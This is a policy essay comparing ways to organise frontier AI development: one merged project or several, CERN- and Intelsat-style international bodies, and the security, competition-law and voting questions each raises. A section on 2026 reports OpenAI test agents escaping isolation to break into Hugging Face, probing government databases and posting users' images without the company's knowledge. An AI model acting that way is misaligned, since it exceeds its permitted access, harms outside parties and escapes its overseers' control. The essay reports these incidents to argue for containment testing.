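If each developer independently has a 10% chance of having its system stolen, the chance of at least one theft is 10% with one developer and 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, with five. Since a thief needs only one copy, this looks like a good argument for a single project.

The result assumes that a single project would also face a 10% chance of theft, which it probably wouldn't. It would have more money for security and closer help from intelligence agencies. It would also be a more valuable target, and Forethought expects it to attract earlier and more serious attacks. A very large project would also have more staff and buildings to protect. The five developers' risks are not fully independent either. If they all rely on the same faulty security software, for example, their weights may be stolen together, and the chance of at least one theft is then lower than 41%.

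Better security at every developer could reduce the risk of theft as much as a merger would. If five developers each cut their yearly chance of theft from 10% to about 2.1%, their combined risk would equal that of a single developer at 10%. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, at which a developer can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Only the top two levels are meant to stop states. He thinks companies won't adopt stricter security on their own because it would slow research and drive staff away, but a government could require it of all developers at once.

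Secrecy in a single project is also less reliable than its supporters suggest. The MAGIC paper cites the Manhattan Project, which the US military kept secret from 1942 to 1946 despite a staff of about 130,000 at its peak. But Ord points out that Soviet spies infiltrated it, and Belfield describes Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist, as perhaps the most important of them.

### A single point of failure

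Bengio argues for several laboratories because any one of them could fail. If a laboratory loses control of its AI, the others can fight it with systems that are at least as capable. If one country's democracy collapses, the remaining democracies will still have comparable AI.

This assumes that the other laboratories' systems could stop a rogue one. If a rogue system could do irreversible damage before they responded, for instance by releasing a biological weapon, each additional laboratory would mainly add another chance for something to go wrong. Bengio's plan also increases the risk from theft, because the laboratories would share their discoveries and a thief could take all of them from any one laboratory. With ten laboratories and a 10% yearly risk of theft at each, the chance of at least one theft in a year is about 65%.

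### Concentration of power

Applying the same calculation to abuse of power can make a monopoly seem safer. If each developer has a 10% yearly chance of trying to seize power with its AI, the chance that at least one tries in a given year is again 41% for five developers and 10% for one.

But stealing one developer's weights does damage however well the others guard theirs, whereas the others may be able to stop a developer's attempt to seize power. The total risk is therefore the chance that somebody tries and nobody stops them. Suppose each of the four rivals has an independent 50% chance of stopping an attempt. One attempt in sixteen succeeds, and the total risk is about 3% a year. If each rival's chance is only 20%, about 41% of attempts succeed and the total risk rises to about 19% a year. A monopolist has no rivals, so its risk stays at 10% unless something else, such as a court or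 an army, can stop it.

Five developers can therefore be safer or more dangerous than one, depending on numbers that nobody knows. The 10% may also not apply to a monopolist, since a monopoly could make an attempt more tempting. The theft calculation does not cover the risk that a monopolist would abuse its power.

Forethought gives several reasons to think rival developers matter. They have the expertise to notice if another developer has secretly trained its AI to serve one person. They also sell their best systems to stay in business, which gives everyone else access to similar capabilities, while a monopolist could keep its best for itself. A single project would also probably work more closely with the government, leaving fewer independent centres of power.

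Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice, if AI progress then accelerated enough. This could happen to the winner of a commercial race as well as to a planned monopoly, so competition is not a safeguard if one developer gets far enough ahead. Hadshar and Davidson suggest making the leading developer sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute.

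### Whether the West should merge its projects

Hadshar and Davidson think merging Western AGI development would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. They are very unsure, and they say no one should be confident that it would be good. They would change their minds if only a merged project could protect its weights, if regulation could not restrain Western companies, or if China could not speed up in response.

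The answer also depends on their estimate of the danger from AI itself. They put the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals at under 10%, which is lower than many other people who work on the problem would put it. Someone who thinks the chance is 50% could accept their account of concentrated power and still prefer one project, if that person expected it to be slower or more careful.

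Some people who favour a merger say it will happen anyway, so governments should plan a good one now. Rising costs push developers out of the market, but they don't necessarily leave just one. If training an AGI cost $100 billion and brought in $250 billion, two developers could split the revenue and both make a profit. Governments can also work closely with several companies, as they already do with defence contractors.

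Hadshar and Davidson conclude that the difference between good and bad versions of each arrangement matters more than the number of projects. For example, a central project could do only the first stage of training and safety tests, while several private companies adapt its models and sell access to them. That would keep some competition while leaving only one organisation to train the largest models. This arrangement would still need a way to enforce the limits on the central project if it became very powerful, and Hadshar and Davidson have not seen a convincing one. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) looks at an international version of the idea, but Forethought describes the series as work in progress and does not plan to pursue most of it.

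### What 2026 showed about trusting developers

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. METR, a non-profit that studies what AI models can do, reported in August 2026 that about 700 agents took part and that they were supposed to be isolated from one another. According to OpenAI's technical report of the same month, the company found out on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack, that its agents were probably responsible.

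*Incumbent Advantage*, a newsletter article critical of the leading companies, says that in other incidents OpenAI's agents spent months probing government databases and separately posted users' images on public websites without the company's knowledge. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, is investigating how OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers contain their agents and disclose such incidents.

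A closed group chosen for technical skill would certainly have included OpenAI, so skill is poor evidence that a developer can control its systems. A licensing authority would have to ask for separate evidence that a developer can contain them, such as a test in which an outside team tried and failed to get an agent out of its test environment. The incidents are weaker evidence for a monopoly. MAGIC's isolated network would make a similar break-in harder, but fewer outsiders would be able to notice if something went wrong in a secret facility.

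The American government has set up its own system for judging new models. In June, President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme that lets officials examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). By August, the government was keeping its rules for these models private, which made smaller developers unhappy (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). There may be good security reasons to withhold details of some tests, but developers need to see the standard to prepare for it, and outsiders need to see it to check whether officials apply it equally.

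On 12 September, Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that month that he asked for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate how fast it advances, and for countries to cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for others. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk of xAI posted "Dario is right".

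Seventeen days later, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. It is one page long and has four parts:

- Each company monitors its models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and for attempts to get into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and fixes any problems.
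- An independent outside auditor checks it too.
- An independent committee of the company's board reads the audits and makes sure that managers act on them.

The Accord sets no deadlines or penalties and names no auditors. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised "tremendous self-policing", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) describes the Accord's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting companies police themselves.

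*Incumbent Advantage* argues that every signatory already had all four layers in some form, and that the Accord asks for less than the companies had publicly demanded earlier that month. It also points to a line in the Accord saying that the measures may later make sense as law. If they became law, the largest companies would have helped write rules they already follow, while smaller developers would have to pay to catch up.

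A company might ask for mandatory audits because it believes AI is dangerous or because it wants to keep out competitors, so this doesn't prove that the companies' calls for caution were insincere. Support for a rule that burdens the leading companies more than their rivals, or that lets an outsider stop one of their releases, would be better evidence of their motives. The Accord contains neither kind of rule. Anthropic's offer to admit outside evaluators goes further, but if the evaluators can only watch and report, the company still makes the final decision.

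### Competition law

Competition law in the United States and the European Union generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce, so a pact between the leading developers to train more slowly, or to hold back models above a certain capability, could be illegal even if their only motive was safety. The Accord commits its signatories to regular meetings and common safety standards, and a president's signature does not by itself exempt them from competition law. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has already warned against letting companies use safety concerns to build a "moat" against competitors.

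This is a particular problem for a closed group that runs itself. MAGIC would avoid it because governments would impose the limit, and a licensing authority would decide on each developer itself. Belfield's partnership would need legal cover for chip companies to favour a single customer. Bengio's laboratories would probably have less difficulty because they would not sell competing products.

Companies can still act individually, as Anthropic did when it offered to admit evaluators. They can usually share safety research more easily than they can agree on a limit on how fast they develop AI. AI companies that want to slow down could leave that limit to governments and pool their tests, as CFC producers did under the ozone treaty. Officials would then have the results they need to set the limit.

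## Building a joint research laboratory: the CERN model

States that do not want to leave AI research to companies could jointly fund a laboratory. CERN, near Geneva, is the usual model. It builds particle accelerators, which make tiny particles collide at very high speed. Physicists from its member states use them for experiments.

### What the founders agreed

After the Second World War, European physics was short of money and losing people to the United States. Kowarski, in *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN*, documents the steps that led to the laboratory: a message from the French physicist Louis de Broglie to a conference in Lausanne in 1949, a UNESCO resolution in 1950, a planning agreement in 1952 and a convention in July 1953. Twelve states took part, including West Germany and communist Yugoslavia. According to Chatham House, a London think tank, CERN began in 1954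 after lobbying by Niels Bohr and other leading scientists.

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* limits the laboratory to pure, fundamental research and whatever is essential to it, and rules out work for military requirements. It also requires CERN to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available.

Each member state sends two delegates to CERN's council, one for the government and one for the country's scientists, but has a single vote. Most decisions need only a simple majority. States that pay more have some protection in the finance committee. For example, to recommend CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026), the committee needed the support of a majority of the states voting, and the supporting states had to pay at least 51% of all contributions between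 them.

Countries' contributions to CERN depend on national income. Under CERN's 2026 scale, Germany pays 20.4% of the total, France 13.0% (159.7 million Swiss francs) and Estonia 0.17% (2.1 million). France's figures imply a total of about 1.23 billion francs.

The members spend most of their effort on one large machine at a time. More than 10,000 scientists and engineers worked on the current one, the Large Hadron Collider, over a decade. CERN estimates that its proposed successor, in a 91-kilometre tunnel, would cost about 15 billion francs. That equals twelve years of members' contributions, so CERN hopes for extra money from countries outside Europe and from private donors.

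### Which of these facts CERN depended on

CERN gives each member state one vote and bases contributions on national income. Another laboratory could easily adopt these rules, but they worked at CERN because of several facts about particle physics that founders cannot control.

CERN's results had little immediate military or commercial value. Governments therefore lost little by publishing them, and large states could accept equal votes with small ones because being outvoted did not threaten their security. Frontier AI has both military and commercial value, so a laboratory that builds the most capable models would not have these advantages. A laboratory that studies how to test models or understand what happens inside them would be much closer to CERN's position.

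No single European state could easily afford CERN's accelerator, and no company wanted to build one. In AI, by contrast, companies already own far more computing power than any public laboratory. Accelerators also stay useful for decades, which gives members time to recover their investment, while AI chips last about four years on average.

CERN did not have to compete with richer employers for staff. According to *CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, it employs about 70% of the world's leading particle physicists. A joint AI laboratory would have to compete for the best researchers with several companies that pay much more than governments do.

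Particle physics was also still worth studying when CERN opened, even though four years had passed between de Broglie's message and the convention. An AI laboratory that took four years to negotiate would start with plans for models that everyone else had stopped using.

### Three different laboratories called a "CERN for AI"

The European version would give Europe its own developer of general-purpose AI. Its supporters want to reduce dependence on American companies and make AI safer. The most detailed plan comes from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels.

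A safety laboratory would study AI systems without trying to build the most capable ones. Chatham House describes a body that would produce public goods such as tests of model robustness, tools for auditing developers and data for finding harmful biases. Gary Marcus, a computer scientist, argues that such a body could take safety research beyond what any one company or country can do. It would resemble the AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues proposed.

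The most ambitious CERN-style proposal is a pooled frontier project. Companies and governments would combine their chips, staff and technical secrets, and the joint project would become the world's leading AI developer. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, has written the most detailed version. Unlike the proposed Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), his project could start without a worldwide ban on competitors.

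### The Centre for Future Generations' plan

In 2024, Juijn and colleagues set out the costs of a joint laboratory that would buy 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", each containing two AI chips, and put them at no more than five sites.

| Item | Cost over three years | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Superchips | €13 billion | €65,000 each |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | €6.5 billion | €14 million per megawatt, for 470 megawatts |
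| Connections between chips | €5 billion | a markup on the price of the chips |
| Staff | €4.5 billion | 3,000 people at €500,000 a year |
| Energy | €1.5 billion | €0.07 per kilowatt-hour |
| Other operations | €1 billion | maintenance and administration |
| **Total** | **€31.5 billion** | |

The energy assumptions actually imply an energy cost of about €0.9 billion, but correcting the error would barely change the total. Almost 80% of the money goes on equipment and buildings, and much of the equipment would need replacing soon after the three years ended.

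Juijn and colleagues want Europe to run between three and ten research programmes on neglected approaches, such as systems with mathematical limits on what they can do, rather than compete with American companies at the methods those companies already use. They still want enough chips to match the leading companies by 2026, because new methods need testing at full scale and because researchers go where the computing power is. Google had ordered at least 400,000 of the same superchips by the time they wrote.

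*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) sets out how the Centre's laboratory would run. Its research structure is modelled on ARPA, the American defence research agency that created the forerunner of the internet. Programme directors would be largely free to hire people and award grants once they had defended their plans to independent experts during a three-month trial. Each programme would end after five to seven years. The laboratory could succeed even if only about a tenth of its programmes met their goals. At least a quarter of its computing and staff budget would go to basic research, since managers might otherwise favour quick results.

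Countries would control the laboratory through a board with one representative each. Unlike at CERN, a country's voting power would depend partly on how much it had invested. The European Commission might have a tie-breaking seat, and companies could advise but not vote. Two boards of independent experts would audit the laboratory and advise on releasing models. An executive director would make the daily decisions.

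The founders would be the countries of the EU and the European Economic Area, along with the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. Full members would pay more, vote and have access to secret work. Partial members would get only the less sensitive research and products. The board could suspend or expel a country that passed technology to outsiders without permission.

Petropoulos and colleagues chose a Joint Undertaking as the legal form, a type of EU body in which public and private partners fund research together. It can admit countries from outside the EU and set its own pay. An organisation under a new treaty, like CERN, would take too long to create. The EU's supercomputing partnership, EuroHPC, is a Joint Undertaking and began work ten months after the Commission proposed it.

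Secret work would happen in a separate part of the laboratory. Most research would be open and could take place at universities and companies across Europe. Anything with dangerous uses would stay with in-house teams, under the third or fourth of RAND's five security levels. The laboratory would publish the weights of its early models. If later models became too dangerous to publish, it would license their weights to approved companies. For the most dangerous models, it would keep the weights and let customers send requests.

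### Brundage's pooled project

In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage sets out the steps in order. Participants would first develop secure chips and data centres, up to the highest of RAND's security levels. They would then pool their safety research, let rival companies look for faults in each other's models, and agree on how much risk to accept. They would combine their resources to build AI well beyond human ability only after completing these steps. Finally, they would distribute its benefits, mostly through weaker versions of the system.

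The order matters because pooled secrets would carry the same risk of theft as in Bengio's network until the security work was done. This order also makes the early steps useful even if the later ones never happen, since companies could test each other's models and demand better security features from Nvidia without merging anything.

Participants could increase their commitment gradually. One company might contribute 1% of its computing power, a second might match it, and the first might then go to 3%. They could also sign contracts that take effect only when enough others have signed. Brundage wants the United States to lead from the start, with its close intelligence allies, the EU and the countries that help make advanced chips. He thinks participants cannot put off the question of China for long.

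Brundage's proposed project, like a merged Western project, would gain time for safety but concentrate power further. He tries to separate the place where the AI runs from the people who control it. A wider range of participants would have to approve the most important decisions, and some decisions might go to people chosen at random. He has not settled how to handle military use, which CERN's founders could simply exclude. He also leaves open how companies would earn money from what they helped to build, which is probably the first thing they would ask about.

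### What the European Commission has paid for

In 2024, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen called for a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does. The money the EU had committed by then went to other projects. According to Juijn and colleagues, EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing initiative, had eight supercomputers with a total of about 32,000 AI chips, many of an older generation. Microsoft alone was aiming for 1.8 million chips by the end of 2024.

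The Commission announced another €800 million for AI computing through EuroHPC over three years. Microsoft was then spending $19 billion a quarter on data centres, or about €800 million every four days. The EU's "AI Factories", which give start-ups and academics access to these computers, could each receive at most €400 million, enough for around 5,000 superchips. In a separate programme, 16 member states shared less than €100 million to train models in their own languages.

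In February 2025 the Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories", which are much bigger computing sites, and in November it began a pilot of RAISE, a network for researchers who use AI in science. Both are joint European efforts, but neither is a laboratory with a single staff and research programme. CERN's physicists share a machine that they designed together for a common purpose, whereas users of a shared supercomputer each bring their own project. The EU has therefore mostly paid for the shared equipment in the CERN model, in this case computing power, which users can also rent from companies.

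### What each version would cost now

Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, adds up the investment plans of those four companies. At rough exchange rates of $1.25 to the franc and $1.15 to the euro, they compare with the public laboratories as follows:

- CERN's members pay about $1.5 billion a year. The four companies planned to invest that much every 19 hours.
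- The Centre's laboratory would cost €10.5 billion a year, or about $12 billion. The companies planned to invest that much every six days.

These figures exaggerate the gap in research, because the companies use many of their chips to serve customers. But the four companies each planned to invest, on average, about fifteen times as much in 2026 as the Centre's laboratory would spend in a year.

The EU could still afford the Centre's plan. It would cost about three quarters as much per year as Horizon Europe, the EU's whole research programme, and the EU borrowed more than €700 billion during the pandemic. But €31.5 billion no longer buys computing power equal to that of the leading companies, as the plan intended. Petropoulos and colleagues reply that the Chinese company DeepSeek did well with relatively little money, and that newer training methods give latecomers a chance. That is a good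 reason to fund unusual research, but a weaker one to expect a lasting place among the leaders, since richer companies can copy a cheap method and run it on more chips.

Juijn and colleagues also argue that a small investment would be wasted, because customers choose the best model and ignore the rest. They illustrate this with a graph of returns against investment, but its numbers are invented. The argument applies to a laboratory that sells models, but a laboratory that publishes a better safety test can be useful to everyone without having the best model.

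A safety laboratory is therefore the most affordable version for states. If it were a tenth the size of the Centre's, with 20,000 superchips and 300 staff, and costs fell in proportion, it would need about €1.05 billion a year, which is less than CERN's members already pay.

The pooled project is affordable only if companies contribute chips they have already bought. If the four companies gave it 1% of their planned investment for 2026, it would receive about $7 billion, nearly five times the yearly contributions CERN receives. States could not replace that money for long if the companies left, so the companies would have a strong bargaining position in any dispute over how to run the project.

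### Openness and the security of weights

CERN's duty to publish would be dangerous for a laboratory with frontier models. Brundage proposes keeping the weights secret but telling outsiders who can change the model's behaviour, what the safety tests found and how the laboratory makes decisions. This is sensible, but he also suggests dividing technical secrets between teams so that one leak does less damage. Staff who see only part of the work are less able to contradict a false statement by their managers, and Brundage admits that too much division could destroy outside trust.

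The Centre's two-tier system has a different weakness. RAND's fourth security level should stop most routine operations by the best state hackers, but only the fifth is meant to stop their top-priority operations. A laboratory that built some of the world's most capable AI would probably be a top-priority target. Juijn and colleagues accept that the laboratory might need the fifth level later, but putting it first, as Brundage does, is safer.

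A safety laboratory has less to protect, but it needs access to models owned by companies, which might refuse for fear of leaks. Researchers could work at the companies' sites or through a connection designed to let them study a model without downloading it. Chatham House points out that some research on the internal workings of models may not need the latest ones. For other research, getting access is probably harder than getting funding. Companies have promised access to selected researchers, but they can interpret a voluntary promise narrowly, so a government that founds such a laboratory should also legally require companies to provide access.

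### Slow procurement

ITER, the fusion experiment, shows how late a joint scientific project can run. Its seven members, which include the EU, the United States, Russia and China, signed an agreement in 2006 to build it in southern France. They contribute mostly parts made by their own industries rather than cash. Engineers must fit together components from factories on three continents, and one late or faulty part can delay the others. ITER was originally planned to start operating in 2016, but in 2024 its managers proposed to begin research in 2034.

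An AI laboratory would be easier to engineer than a fusion project. Chatham House notes that AI chips and servers are modular, so a laboratory can add them in batches, and that it can buy the same products as everyone else. But it could tolerate much less delay, because a chip that arrived five years late would already be older than the average working life of an AI chip, whereas a fusion magnet would still be usable. The laboratory's members would have to contribute cash to a single buyer, which would order each generation of chips separately instead of committing the whole budget to the first.

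Brundage concedes that his project could become a huge, ineffective bureaucracy. He recommends leaving companies to do what they do better, such as designing chips, and deciding in advance how to wind the project down if it fails. ITER's members would have found the second recommendation hard to follow, because every government had factories and jobs that depended on the project.

### Talent and pay

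The Centre budgets €500,000 a year for each employee, far more than most public bodies pay. Juijn and colleagues report that companies such as Google DeepMind have offered top researchers millions of dollars in shares. According to figures they cite, only 71% of AI researchers who went to graduate school in Europe stay there to work, and more than 13% go to the United States.

A public laboratory can offer researchers large amounts of computing power, a purpose other than profit and freedom to publish. The UK's AI Safety Institute recruited well-known researchers quickly with a similar appeal. But Petropoulos and colleagues also report that EuroHPC, the body whose legal form they recommend, had trouble hiring. The EU's auditors found that it had added only 21 people, for a total of 36. The Centre's laboratory would need more than eighty times as many. EuroHPC blamed its small administrative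 staff and the shortage of specialists, but it had also chosen restrictive employment rules that the law did not require.

How hard it is to staff a joint laboratory depends on what the laboratory does. One that develops models but trails the leading companies will struggle to keep ambitious engineers, who can work on better models elsewhere. A safety laboratory needs fewer people and can be the best place in the world for a particular kind of research. But Ho and colleagues warned that it might draw safety researchers away from the companies, where they can notice problems early.

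### Whether a laboratory distracts from binding limits

Some supporters of an international treaty argued in 2026 that governments should stop discussing a CERN for AI. They think the politically realistic version, a European developer that tries to catch up, would remain a few generations behind and do little for safety. They say merging all the leading companies and pausing development might do a lot for safety, but they don't expect the companies to agree. They think enforcement and political will are what is missing, and they want states to agree first on which capabilities to prohibit and then on an inspectorate.

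A joint laboratory set up as a European AI developer would be a poor way to reduce catastrophic risk, because putting another model on the market does not restrain the existing ones and may add to the competition. A government could still want the laboratory for economic independence, but it should say so and judge the spending on that basis.

The argument is much weaker against a safety laboratory. States can prohibit a capability, but someone has to develop a test that detects it, and inspectors need staff who understand the models. If researchers still don't know how to make advanced AI reliable, as the Centre and Brundage both believe, someone has to use the time a treaty gains to work out how. Chatham House sees a laboratory as an addition to regulation and treaties. Negotiations are cheap, so a laboratory need not compete with them for money, but it does compete for the attention of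 ministers, who may prefer opening a laboratory to arguing with companies. A safety laboratory would be a distraction if governments used it as a reason to postpone limits.

### Signs that a project is going wrong

Arguments about the site are an early sign of trouble for a joint laboratory. CERN's founders chose Geneva before they signed the convention, which names the city in its first article. Moving the seat requires the approval of two thirds of all member states. ITER's members spent years choosing between France and Japan. An AI laboratory can put its researchers in a large city and its chips wherever electricity is cheap, so negotiators have more sites to divide among members, but they may create too many. Juijn and colleagues set a limit of five computing sites because chips that train a model together must exchange data very quickly. A plan with a site for every member is probably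 no longer designed for training large models.

Another sign is that nationality decides who does which work. CERN itself keeps national accounts. CERN's *Member States’ Industrial Returns and Statuses* defines a return coefficient as

return coefficient = a state's share of the value of supply contracts ÷ its share of the budget.

A country that pays 10% of CERN's budget and wins 8% of its contracts by value has a return coefficient of 0.8, and CERN classes anything below 1 as poorly balanced. CERN's *Annual Procurement Report 2025* records that the laboratory met its target for these returns for the second year running. So some bargaining over contracts is compatible with good science. ITER's members went further and divided the machine itself among themselves. The equivalent in an AI laboratory would be to promise each country a research programme or a model in its own language before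 comparing the proposals.

Budget problems can also be an early sign of trouble. Member states commit to CERN for at least seven years, according to Petropoulos and colleagues. An AI laboratory that depends on annual funding pledges cannot confidently order its next generation of chips. If the share for basic research falls below the promised quarter, managers are probably prioritizing products. Senior posts still unfilled after the first year would suggest that the pay rules or the mission are wrong.

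The most useful measure of a safety laboratory is how long its researchers wait for access to a new model. If they usually get it after the public does, the laboratory can explain accidents but has little chance to prevent them. In a pooled project, governments should watch what the members hold back. A company that sends its second-best engineers and trains its strongest model outside the project is still competing with it, and a vote on the project's pace would let that company slow down a rival.

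## Dividing votes, money and control among members: the Intelsat model

CERN's members can accept one vote each because little money or power depends on the result. States that built frontier AI together would have to divide both money and power, and the usual example of how to do this is Intelsat. The United States and its allies used Intelsat to build the first worldwide network of communications satellites in the 1960s.

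In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar argue for copying Intelsat. In their view, it shows that states can jointly build a technology with commercial and strategic value, and that the leading country can gain by sharing it.

### Why the United States shared its lead

Communications satellites relay telephone calls and television between distant places. The United States launched the first one in 1958, while Europe had no launcher of its own until 1979. The American government could have built a network alone, and its allies put no serious pressure on it to share.

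The United States had other reasons to do so. It was losing the space race and wanted a quick success. Two days after Yuri Gagarin's flight in April 1961, President Kennedy asked his aides how to win, and the plan he accepted included the moon landing and a global satellite system. He also wanted developing countries to get their satellite service from the United States and not turn communist. Grosselin says that Washington's early space policy put collaboration with such countries ahead of short-term profit. A global system also needed ground stations abroad, which other governments had to build or at least allow.

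The likely alternative was a monopoly run by AT&T, the American telephone company. AT&T planned medium-altitude satellites, which move across the sky and need expensive ground stations to follow them. The company had little commercial reason to serve poor countries. Officials preferred geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the Earth. Three of them cover almost everywhere except the polar regions, according to *Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1965), a note in an American law journal.

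In 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private company with some government influence. Telecommunications companies and the public each got half the shares and six seats on the board, and the president appointed the other three directors. In August 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed an interim agreement that founded Intelsat. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered the world by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

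COMSAT was the American member of Intelsat, so it cast the American votes, and it also managed the system for the other members. Working under a committee of the members, it drew up budgets, recommended which satellites to buy and chose most of the contractors. Abbott Washburn, an American negotiator, told the COMSAT History Project that Intelsat was "very much a creature of the United States" for its first six years.

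### Investment, returns and contracts

The treaty gave each member a quota, a percentage that set its share of costs, ownership and votes. Negotiators estimated the quotas from international telephone traffic. The members expected the satellites to cost $200 million, according to the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). The American quota of 61% therefore came to $122 million and the British quota of 8.4% to $16.8 million. No member had to contribute to costs above the estimate. If a member declined, the others could pay its part and take a larger quota.

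Users paid for satellite capacity at a rate that covered

repayment of capital + a return on capital + running costs.

The first two parts went to the members in proportion to their quotas. If they came to $10 million in a year, Britain would have received $840,000 no matter how much it had used the satellites. A country with little traffic could therefore earn money on its investment.

COMSAT had to ask for competing bids and buy the best equipment at the best price. It tried to spread the work between countries according to their quotas only if bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery. The members' committee had to approve any contract above $500,000. ITER's members did nearly the opposite when they divided the machine between their own industries before building it. Intelsat's bidding rule probably favoured American companies, since COMSAT and Intelsat relied heavily on firms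 such as Boeing, Lockheed and Hughes, which Pelton (2025) calls a key resource.

Allies got access to the technology in return. Contractors normally had to disclose inventions from the work, and every member could use them in the satellite system without paying royalties. The treaty made an exception for launchers, which could also carry nuclear weapons.

### Which allies could block what

The members' committee tried to reach unanimous decisions and usually did. When it failed, a majority of votes was enough for most matters, and the United States had a majority by itself. But on fourteen subjects, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's votes by at least 12.5 points. These subjects included the type of satellite, budgets, charges, large contracts, the terms for new members and COMSAT's pay as manager.

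The American quota was 61, so a decision needed 73.5 votes. The other eighteen members had 39 votes between them, so nothing on the list could pass without the United States. The United States needed 12.5 of those 39 votes to pass a proposal it supported, so the others had to withhold more than 26.5 to block it.

If the committee had not decided after sixty days, the requirement fell from 12.5 to 8.5 points for decisions on budgets, contracts, launches and the type of satellite for global coverage. Opponents then needed more than 30.5 votes to block a decision.

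| Members voting against | Votes | Could they block at first? | After sixty days, on the four subjects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | No | No |
| Britain, France and West Germany | 20.6 | No | No |
| The same three with Canada and Australia | 27.1 | Yes | No |
| All the European members | 30.5 | Yes | No |
| All the European members and Japan | 32.5 | Yes | Yes |

The lower figure exactly matched the combined votes of Canada, Australia and Japan, which the United States had brought into the negotiations as a counterweight to Europe. If those three sided with the Americans, a united Europe could delay the choice of satellite for sixty days but not prevent it. A united Europe did keep a lasting veto over subjects such as charges and COMSAT's pay. Britain, the closest American ally, had 8.4 votes, so its support alone would not have been enough for the United States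 even after sixty days.

New members reduced everyone's quota in proportion, but the treaty limited the newcomers' combined original quotas to 17%. MacAskill and Hadshar give the initial American share as 60.1% and say that this limit kept it from ever falling below 50.5%. Those figures are inconsistent, because

60.1 × (1 − 0.17) = 49.9.

The treaty's annex lists the American quota as 61.0, as does the law journal's note, which gives

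61.0 × (1 − 0.17) = 50.6.

The digits were probably swapped by mistake. The difference matters, because with 49.9% the United States could have lost ordinary votes.

The newcomers also weakened Europe's veto, because their votes counted towards the 12.5 points. Once they held about 4.4% of the votes, the three non-European allies' share had fallen from 8.5% to about 8.1%, and the two groups together had the 12.5 points. The United States could then pass anything without votes from the European founders. MacAskill and Hadshar write that important decisions needed at least some European votes, but the rule guaranteed this only at the start. A designer who wants to protect particular members has to require their agreement directly.

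### How the balance changed

European countries accepted American control in 1964 partly because the treaty promised a permanent agreement later, and they expected to be in a stronger position by then. By the time of the negotiations, Intelsat had about 69 members, and Washburn recalled that they wanted an international organisation instead of an American-dominated one. The permanent agreement took effect in February 1973. Its text appears in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981).

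Votes on the new board of governors still depended on use of the satellites, but no governor could cast more than 40% of the votes. The other governors divided any excess equally, which helped the smallest most. A substantive decision needed the support of either at least four governors who together held two thirds of the votes, or all but three governors, however many votes they held.

With 40% of the votes, the United States could still prevent the others from reaching two thirds. But any seventeen governors on a board of twenty could pass a decision against it, so it needed three others to be sure of blocking one, which it could do alone in 1964. The agreement also created an assembly in which each state had one vote, and Intelsat's own staff took over management from COMSAT by 1979.

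The interim rules barred members from setting up their own regional systems, but the 1973 agreement let them do so after a consultation. Intelsat then lost business to domestic and regional satellites and later to fibre-optic cables. After the Cold War, the United States had less interest in winning over developing countries with satellites, and the members privatised Intelsat in 2001.

### MacAskill's design for AGI

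In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill adapts the 1964 agreement into a plan for AI and includes a draft treaty. Members would need the project's permission to train any model using more than 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the limit in the MAGIC plan. The project would pay one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop AGI. He tentatively prefers this near-monopoly to the feasible alternatives, but worries about bureaucracy and concentrated power.

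There would be nine founders. Five are the "Five Eyes" countries, which already share intelligence: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join them because of their part in making chips. The founders would divide the equity, meaning ownership of the project, as follows:

- The United States would have 52%.
- The eight other founders would have 15% between them.
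- Non-members "in good standing", which train no frontier models without permission and do not attack members, would share 10%. Half of this would go equally to each country and half in proportion to population.
- The remaining 23% would be for sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals.

Members would have votes in proportion to their equity, but companies and individuals would have no votes. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed instead that investors around the world could own shares in AI developers.) Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as setting the AI's basic goals, deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

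How much the first of these tests restrains the United States depends on which shares carry votes.

| Shares that vote | Total | American share of votes | Further points needed for two thirds |
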